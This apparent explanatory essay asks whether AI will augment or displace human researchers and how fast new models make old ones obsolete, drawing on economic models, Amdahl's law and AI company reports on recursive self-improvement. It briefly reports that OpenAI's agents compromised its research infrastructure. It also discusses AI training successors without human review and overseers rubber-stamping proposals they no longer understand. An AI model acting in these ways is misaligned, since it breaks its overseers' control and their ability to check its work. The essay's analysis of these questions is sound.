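# Will AI help or displace human innovators, and will each new AI model make the last one obsolete?

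## What it means to displace an innovator or make a model obsolete

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an invention that helps make other inventions. Chemists use it to search for drug molecules, mathematicians use it to find proofs, and AI companies use it to write the code for their next system. This raises two questions. The first is whether AI will extend what human researchers can do or take over their work. The second is how useful an AI model remains, what it sells for, and how long it stays in use after a newer one is released, since each new model tends to outdo the last.

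AI augments human researchers when it helps them achieve more while they still choose the questions and judge the results. It displaces them when it takes over research work that people did, up to and including choosing the questions, so that progress no longer depends on people. Both can happen in the same laboratory at the same time because innovation involves several kinds of work.

### The stages of innovation

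An innovator picks a question, forms an idea about the answer, builds something based on the idea, tests it, judges the result, and shares it with other people. In practice the order is looser, and a failed test often sends a researcher back to the question. Authors divide the process differently. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses four stages: question, idea, design and testing. The research group Epoch AI lists six for AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses that list to sort the work done by the company's AI agents.

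Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The team's question arises because no known molecule does this. At the idea stage, the team narrows the search to a family of molecules and decides what would count as success. It then designs specific candidates and tests them in the laboratory. AI has helped most at the design stage, where there are too many candidates for a person to survey and plenty of data to learn from. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the folded shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A scientist who used to spend months working out such shapes may lose that part of the job, while a colleague who decides which proteins to study has gained a tool.

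People and AI can also divide the work within a single stage. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study in which the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for facial features that sway judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm found patterns and altered mug shots to make release more likely, and human evaluators compared the original and altered pictures to work out what had changed. They identified good grooming, which anybody might have guessed, and a fuller face, which an unaided person would probably never have picked out of a large set of photographs.

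Agrawal and colleagues model the output of new ideas as Ȧ = ω × A × S, where A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. Productivity is ω = α × β × γ × δ, with one factor for each stage, so a stage that hardly works lowers output however good the others are. The formula gives no new ideas without scientists, so it assumes that AI aids people rather than replacing them. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they expect human judgment to stay hard for AI for about ten years but do not rule out that AI will eventually match it. A model of displacement would need an equation in which output holds up as S falls to zero.

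The formula probably overstates the benefit of partial help, since it turns a tenfold gain at one stage into a tenfold gain overall. When stages happen one after another, the overall gain is smaller. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of them spent on building. If AI cuts the building to one week, the project takes three weeks. Even if building were instant, the project would still take two weeks, which is only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once Claude, its AI model, was producing most of the company's code, human code review became the new bottleneck.

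Within each stage, the work also differs by seniority. A new engineer at Anthropic gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. More experienced engineers get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build. As of mid-2026, Anthropic judged that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. OpenAI offers a small example of displacement in less senior work. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell in 2026 as AI agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Its members kept their jobs and turned to improving other systems.

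Conversely, AI may be able to do a job that people still hold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research "automatable" once AI can, without human researchers' help, make improvements at least as good as theirs at equal cost. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in research for some time after that. Head counts are therefore a poor test of displacement in either direction.

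Judging is the hardest stage to assign to either people or AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their own output, and classifies them by who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic signal such as a test suite may check changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may check and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the surveyed work keeps a human auditor. The survey also separates checking whether a result meets a standard from choosing what is worth checking. Better automatic checkers make only the first task easier. The second includes much of what scientists call research taste, the sense of which questions to pursue and when to drop them.

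### How companies make a new model generation

A model generation is a newly trained AI model, or family of models, that its developer offers as the successor to an earlier one. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Developers arrive at the weights through training rather than writing them by hand, a process the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

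Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

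Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. An important part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from automatically checking the answer or running tests on the code. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add safety filters and tools such as web search, and release the product.

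That sequence leaves out most of the work, because the training run that produces a named model comes at the end of a long period of trying things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12% of this spending. These estimates cover only three companies and depend on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were, but all three suggest that developers spend more on computing power to work out what to train than on the final training run.

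It also needs people, or something that can do their work. Researchers decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and engineers write the code and keep the machines running. OpenAI says that for a single improvement, someone has to design it, write the tests that measure it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge it into the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. These are the stages of innovation as they occur in the AI industry, and AI can help or displace people at each one.

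A developer can improve a model by using more computing power for training or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. Such methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of ability takes less computation to reach. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

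Product names make the boundaries between model generations look clearer than they are. Developers keep adjusting models after release and connect them to databases of recent facts, so they don't have to repeat all of pretraining. A model can therefore improve without being renamed, and developers can also use an old base model in a product with a new name.

### Three senses of "obsolete"

A model is surpassed when a newer one beats it on ability, though the older model can still do the work it did before. One widely used measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken more than one. Good results on harder benchmarks earn a higher score, which allows comparison across years even after the best models have reached the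 ceiling of the older tests. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. As with degrees Celsius, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130. The abilities of current models also vary widely from task to task, so a model with a lower ECI may still be the better choice for a particular job.

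A model is devalued when its developer can no longer charge the same price for it. An old edition of a textbook loses most of its resale value when a new edition appears, even if hardly a page has changed. An AI model can be devalued by a better rival or by a cheaper one that is just as good. Developers can produce cheap rivals through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that is already there, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, and concludes that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of ability.

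A model is retired when its developer withdraws it from service. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, users lose access because they have no copy of their own. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a model even if its developer stops updating it or tries to withdraw it.

A model can be obsolete in one sense but not in the others. A firm that has built its software around an older model may keep paying for it long after a better one exists, and a developer may retire a model to free up chips even though many customers still like it.

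In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the term "creative destruction" for the process in which innovations replace older ones and make them obsolete. He developed the idea from the work of Karl Marx and used it to explain economic innovation and the business cycle.

### Where the two questions meet

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described an invention that would displace human inventors. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.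 Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it. People could still invent, but their displacement would be complete because progress would no longer depend on them.

In Good's account, the answer to both questions becomes yes at the same moment, because people lose their part in invention and each machine soon designs one that surpasses it. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at that same work. How much of the work AI must do before the term applies is disputed. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in 2026 that this had not happened yet. The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)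 uses it for AI accelerating the development of future AI, which is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

However, AI could displace human innovators without quickly making each model obsolete. Even if AI did all the research at a leading company, new generations might arrive slowly because each improvement was harder to find than the last or because experiments had to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise these objections to Good's conclusion, and whether they hold depends on quantities that economists are only starting to measure. People can also slow development deliberately. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

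New AI models have already replaced old ones quickly without displacing human innovators. Until early 2025, people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. From 2023 on, they sometimes copied in a short snippet from a chatbot, but Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that went into the company's codebase. Human ideas and a growing supply of chips were still enough for Claude 2 and Claude 3 to replace their predecessors. Anthropic thinks the most likely near future is a faster version of this, in which AI does most of the development while people still set the research directions and judge the results. Models would go out of date quickly, and the people who choose the directions would matter more than before because each of them would be steering far more work.

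If AI displaced human researchers in AI research, it would not necessarily displace them in other sciences. An AI company can test many of its ideas on computers within hours, but nobody can learn that quickly what a drug does to patients who take it for decades, however good the system that designed the molecule.

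## The view that AI will extend human innovation

People can believe that AI is powerful and still expect it to extend human innovation. Agrawal and colleagues put AI in the same class as the printing press, a technology that helps people develop other technologies in almost every field, and they expect it to cut years from some scientific work. But they doubt it can do all of research, and they think the parts left to people will become more valuable as AI improves at the rest.

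### Discovery as a search through combinations

Agrawal and colleagues treat a discovery as a new combination of existing ideas. One of their examples is the work that won Richard Robson a share of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others. Robson tried to build a similar structure from copper ions and four-armed molecules, relying on the attraction between them. Most chemists at the time would have expected a disordered tangle, but he got a regular crystal with large cavities. Chemists can vary the ions and molecules to make a vast number of related materials, known as metal-organic frameworks.

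There are far too many combinations of ideas to try them all. A field with A ideas has 2^A − 1 combinations, which is about a million for 20 ideas and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Agrawal and colleagues therefore assume that a team can consider only a small selection, whose size is proportional to A. If each combination in the selection has a small chance of being good enough to pursue, the team's chance of finding an idea is 1 − e^(−βA), or roughly βA when the chance is low. β is higher for teams that are better at picking which combinations to consider.

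The other three factors in their productivity formula are α, the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period; γ, the chance that a single test of a design succeeds; and δ, the number of tests a scientist can run in the period.

At the design stage, a better search can greatly reduce the number of tests a team needs. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate molecules binds to the protein a team wants to target. If the team picks molecules at random, it will need about half a million tests on average. If it uses an AI model whose suggestions succeed one time in a hundred, it will need about a hundred. The scientists still choose the protein and run the tests. Real searches are much larger. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, puts the number of druglike molecules at around 10^60.

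AI can also help a team find questions. Some questions come from patterns in the data, and others from observations that contradict expectations. Agrawal and colleagues describe how Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the mug-shot study, and Ashesh Rambachan automated part of the search for such contradictions. Their algorithm learns to predict people's choices and then looks for cases that contradict a given theory, such as expected utility theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. A researcher has to supply the theory and then work out which anomalies are interesting and which are noise.

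### Why some fields gain more than others

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named three conditions that make a design problem suitable for AI. The problem must have too many combinations to try one by one, a clear measure of success to train on, and enough data, which can be simulated if necessary. Much of biology and materials science meets all three. DeepMind's GNoME system, for example, predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystal structures and picked out 380,000 as stable, which spared researchers many computationally intensive simulations.

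In physics, AI helps with some kinds of work more than others. At the Large Hadron Collider, AI systems filter trillions of particle collisions, far more than people could look through. Theoretical physics involves searching among concepts, with much less data for AI to learn from. As of March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues thought that AI could rediscover known equations but struggled to produce a new framework. They quote Hassabis's proposed test for human-level AI, which is whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

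Which fields suit AI can change quickly. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old conjecture in pure mathematics by using methods from another branch of the subject, an approach human experts had missed. Agrawal and colleagues had expected combining distant ideas to depend on people. *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, explains that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, so a model can learn by trial and error without a large supply of human examples. A field that seems to have little data may therefore suit AI well if its results are easy to check.

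AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, provides some of the best evidence on what happens to scientists in a field that meets the conditions. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with their experiments. Basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known, so scientists are working on proteins they used to neglect. Hill and Stein found no sign so far of a similar rise in early-stage drug development. Agrawal and colleagues cite Cavalli's 2024 finding that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

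This is good evidence that AI augments human innovators, although the tool does only one job. An AI agent that could also design the experiments and interpret the results would be a harder test of that view.

### Why judgment could become more valuable

Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" to mean the ability to tell what matters about a situation, practically and morally, and to guess what caused it or what would change it. They expect judgment to become more valuable as candidate ideas become easier to generate. A chemist with ten candidate molecules and money for ten tests can test them all. If AI gives her 10,000 candidates and her budget stays the same, her results depend almost entirely on which ten she picks.

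AI can rank candidate drugs, but often there is no single best order, because one drug may work better while another is safer. An AI system can identify the drugs for which no safer alternative is equally effective, but somebody then has to decide how much of one quality to give up for the other. The need for human judgment here is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it does not rely on AI being bad at anything. People may want to make such choices themselves even if an AI system could predict what they would choose.

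Other kinds of judgment are about getting the facts right. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to screen metal-organic frameworks that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the materials the team identified would bind the gas properly, and one wished that the researchers "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A.J. Medford, one of the researchers, replied that the team was trying out new techniques and had not set out to identify materials conclusively. Agrawal and colleagues use the episode to show that somebody has to check whether a promising prediction makes physical sense.

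AI could learn to do that kind of checking, and Agrawal and colleagues' ten-year forecast for human judgment is only an assumption. One of their own illustrations, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, suggests that ten years may be too long. In each puzzle, a person sees two or three examples and works out the rule behind them. Leading models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024, but OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by the end of that year. The puzzles' creators released a harder version in 2025, and by January 2026 the best systems scored 54.2% on it, against about 60% for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but to persist across the wide range of things that people judge well.

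The Transmitter's essayist is more willing to say what would end each human role. People will choose research directions until AI knows better than they do which questions they want answered, and they will sharpen vague concepts until AI is better at that kind of reasoning. They will do experiments by hand until robots improve, which the essayist thinks is many years away. They will also check findings and pick out the important ones until readers trust AI more than other people to do it. The essay compares this to the textile industry. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s, and the cheap yarn brought hand-loom weavers a boom that drew new people into the trade, until power looms ended it in the early 1800s. Biologists could have a similar boom if AI makes their experiments more worthwhile, and it could end in a similar way.

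Some scientists may gain much more than others while augmentation lasts. In another model by Agrawal and colleagues, scientists who know how to use AI take over tasks from those who don't, and the wage gap between the two groups widens. Training more people makes skilled users less scarce, which narrows the gap and raises total output. The three economists therefore see training as important for getting the benefits of AI.

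### Is there a shortage of research?

Even an AI that is very productive at research need not displace human researchers if the world is short of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, makes the best-known case that it is. As Agrawal and colleagues explain, Bloom and his co-authors call research productivity constant if the same number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth year after year. They consistently found that research productivity was falling across a range of fields.

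Agrawal and colleagues write the growth rate of ideas as ω × S, where ω is productivity and S is the number of scientists. If productivity halves, a field needs twice as many scientists to keep growing at the same rate. Bloom and his co-authors set a demanding standard, because productivity in this sense can fall even while each researcher produces more in absolute terms. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the semiconductor industry, where each researcher may achieve more than a predecessor did, but not enough to maintain the same percentage growth without extra people.

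The long record of economic growth is consistent with this view. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none raised the average for long. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) raises the possibility, which he calls the pessimistic view, that those inventions kept growth from slowing and that AI will do the same for a while. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points to the large number of researchers the economy has already added. Countries cannot keep multiplying their researchers indefinitely, so AI could do work that there would never have been enough people to do.

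However, a shortage of research creates a need for human researchers only if AI cannot do all of the work without them. If AI could do every part at a lower cost, a company could use it to fill the gap and replace its existing staff as well.

### Weak links

Jones argues that innovation will need people for a long time. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix, a laborious calculation on a table of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

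Economists call such remaining tasks weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Cold weather had made the shuttle's inexpensive rubber seals brittle, and their failure destroyed it regardless of the quality of its other parts. Jones compares production to a chain of 20 links, in which making 17 infinitely strong may do little to strengthen the chain.

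For a project whose steps follow one another, Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that share. Suppose AI makes 90% of a project ten times faster. The untouched part still takes 10% of the original time and the rest now takes 9%, so the project takes 19% as long as before, which is 5.3 times faster. If AI did the 90% instantly, the project would be ten times faster, and no further improvement at those tasks would speed it up more.

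| Share of the work sped up (s) | Ten times faster (k = 10) | A hundred times faster (k = 100) | Instant (k unlimited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

People who do the slow tasks can benefit. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists because he expected AI to read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and cheaper scan-reading makes the other parts more valuable. Jones thinks a job's pay can rise when AI automates 75% of its tasks, but falls when AI can do all of them, as with driving for Uber.

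Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They calculate how much output would rise if machines did a share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, with unlimited productivity. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, this reduces to 1/(1 − s), the same as the last column of the table. At their preferred value of 0.3, automating 90% of the work would multiply output by only 2.7. At 0.75, it would multiply output by 1,000.

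Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5 an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, automating all of it without limit would raise output by just under 20%. These calculations leave out any new ideas the automated researchers might have, and people who expect explosive growth think most of the gain would come from those ideas.

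### What if the share of automated work keeps growing?

The main objection to the weak-links argument is that s will not stay at 90%. New models can do tasks that earlier ones could not, so the slow part of the work shrinks. Raising s from 90% to 99% lifts the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100, and at 100% there is no maximum. Bayesian Investor raises this objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links largely explain the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' much higher expectations.

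Jones and Tonetti agree that the automated share of tasks, s, grows, and they attribute most past prosperity to that growth. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Without any further automation after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is the output it gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. Yet overall growth did not speed up as the automated share rose. The table helps explain why. Even if machines did their tasks instantly, automating the first 50% of tasks would only double the pace, and most of the possible gain would come from automating the last few percent.

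They then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. For about 75 years, it makes hardly any difference whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth becomes explosive around 2060.

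The reply concedes a lot, since Jones himself says that growth could explode, "but slowly". He and his critics disagree largely about dates. In his fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then.

The estimates behind the simulations are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti got their automation figures by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". With their preferred settings, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

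An average for the whole economy may also be a poor guide to a particular field of research. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the effect of AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. AI could perform a large share of the tasks in software research, and be highly productive at them, long before it does the same in cancer research, because so much software research takes place on a computer.

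The weak-links argument is better evidence that AI will speed up innovation gradually than that people will remain part of it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people do the tasks that machines have not taken over, so the tasks that slow progress also require human labor. But the slowest step in a laboratory may be waiting for cells to grow, and at an AI company it may be waiting for chips. Those delays would hold back progress just as much if no human researchers were left.

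## The view that AI will take over innovation, including the design of its successors

Other writers expect AI research to eventually stop needing human researchers. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research nonprofit, take this possibility seriously, as do Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2026) expects each leading AI company's workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI agents.

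Favaro and Clark call full automation plausible but not inevitable. Writing on his own, Clark estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Good's 1965 argument assumed a machine that was better than people at every intellectual task, but the current argument assumes only an AI that is as good as people at AI research. The argument is roughly that AI research is largely software work, which AI can learn to do because computers can check it. Once one model is good enough, a company can run a huge number of copies. On this view, AI can also learn to judge what to work on, so people would have nothing left to do at any stage.

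Some of the people making this case have a financial interest in it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published Favaro and Clark's essay in June 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) thinks some skepticism is healthy, but wonders whether any company would advertise its product by stressing how much damage it could do.

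### Software work that a computer can check

Ball describes AI research as work such as finding optimizations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. He thinks much of this is software engineering. He asks readers to assume that substantial automation is coming soon, because he considers the debate largely settled, and spends his essay on what would follow.

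Favaro and Clark defend this view more fully, arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that kind of work.

A computer can check code much as it checks a proof, so AI can also learn to write code by trial and error. Such learning can be very fast. In a January 2026 interview reported by Business Standard, Demis Hassabis cited DeepMind's AlphaZero as an example. It started with only the rules of chess, played at master level by midday and reached world-champion level by the evening.

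In an automatically scored test of one kind of AI research, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark warn that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect the same gain in a real training run.

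Skeptics have been wrong about this part of the argument before. In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the industry was "very far" from AI that could do fairly simple software engineering on its own. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because another copy of Claude judged the successes.

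However, some AI research is hard to score. A program can measure how fast code runs, but it cannot easily determine whether a surprising result matters, or whether a method that works on a small model will still work on a large one.

### Running many copies

Training an AI model is expensive, but a company can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a top researcher takes decades to train and can't be copied. Davidson told Transformer that the people behind the biggest innovations in AI might number only in the "double digits". If AI reached their level, a company could have thousands or millions of such researchers working around the clock.

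Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

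Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had groups of AI agents write research proposals and measured how closely the proposals matched what human researchers later published. Even groups made up to 17 times larger did not come near the human level.

More copies can make up for poor judgment when experiments are cheap. Suppose one in ten of a skilled researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an AI's. On average, the researcher needs ten experiments to find a good idea, and the AI needs a hundred. The AI's ninety extra experiments add only $900 if each costs $10, but $90 million if each costs $1 million. A company with a million AI researchers and a limited supply of chips would therefore care a lot about which ideas its researchers tried.

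### Can AI learn judgment?

Favaro and Clark agree that people still have the advantage in judgment, but they suspect judgment may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. They point out that AI models once struggled to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles.

Their main evidence is a comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. They looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, they found a point where the researcher took the work off course for a time. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each one for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

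Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, random variation could shift either figure by about eight percentage points, but the direction of the change fits Favaro and Clark's argument.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Favaro and Clark deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. When they ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, Claude would win most decisions overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their choices. The judge was also a Claude model, and for the moments when the researcher had gone wrong, it had information showing that the researcher's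 step had turned out badly, while Claude's suggestion was untried. All these decisions came within investigations already under way. Choosing which investigations to start is a different skill, and probably a harder one to test.

Later in 2026, Anthropic assessed the risks of its newer model, Mythos 5.1, and still placed it "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers.

Other researchers have tried to train judgment directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system trained to predict which of two competing research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. The system was right 63.6% of the time, while leading models of the period did no better than guessing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports a similar success with a vaguer goal. It describes a model trained to propose ideas using signals of what the scientific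 community values, such as citations. The model's ideas were rated as having more potential impact than those of the comparison models. Both results suggest that AI can learn some judgment when it has a signal to learn from. Citations are an imperfect signal, though, because they also reward work on fashionable topics.

Zhong and colleagues found less encouraging results. They gave agents based on six AI models access to research published up to the end of 2025, in four areas of computing, and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals resembled the papers only 18% as closely in their ideas and about 26% as closely in the literature they cited. The agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely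 arrived at the same concrete approaches.

Zhong and colleagues checked whether AI agents were finding good research ideas that people had missed. They asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so the agents did not seem to be finding such ideas.

Several of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the human authors could draw on work that came out after the agents' cutoff. A stronger model might do much better. But the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones did, which would be surprising if research taste improved with each generation.

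Favaro and Clark expect progress to speed up even if AI never acquires good taste, but in that case it would be helping researchers rather than replacing them. The argument for displacement depends mainly on the claim that AI can learn judgment, and so far the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence on software.

### When would people no longer be needed?

Even if AI learned judgment, it might be hard to say when people had stopped being necessary. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group trying to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The group soon ran into the dispute over what the term covers. Its members wondered, for example, whether it would include an AI that did everything except buy the hardware, or everything except approve its own proposals.

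Conitzer worries that people would keep approving proposals they no longer understood because the AI assured them the proposals were safe. He compares this to a judge who must decide on bail after a computer has labeled the defendant "high-risk". Judges may be reluctant to overrule even a simple system in a courtroom they know well, and a far more capable AI would be harder to argue with. People would then still formally have the final say, but progress would hardly depend on their judgment.

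Conitzer also tried a small experiment that anyone could repeat. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, without telling it how. It did so after that single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the one that built it. He concludes mainly that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps by itself, which is not the same as having the ideas that would make a successor better. He adds that researchers sometimes stumble on good ideas just by trying many things.

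The handover of AI development from people to AI may be too gradual to notice. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 paper by scientists in China that sorts self-improving AI into five levels, from systems that people largely develop to systems that improve the way they improve themselves. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that with such a slow handover "there may never be an obvious 'last' model built by humans".

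### Hardware and testing in the real world

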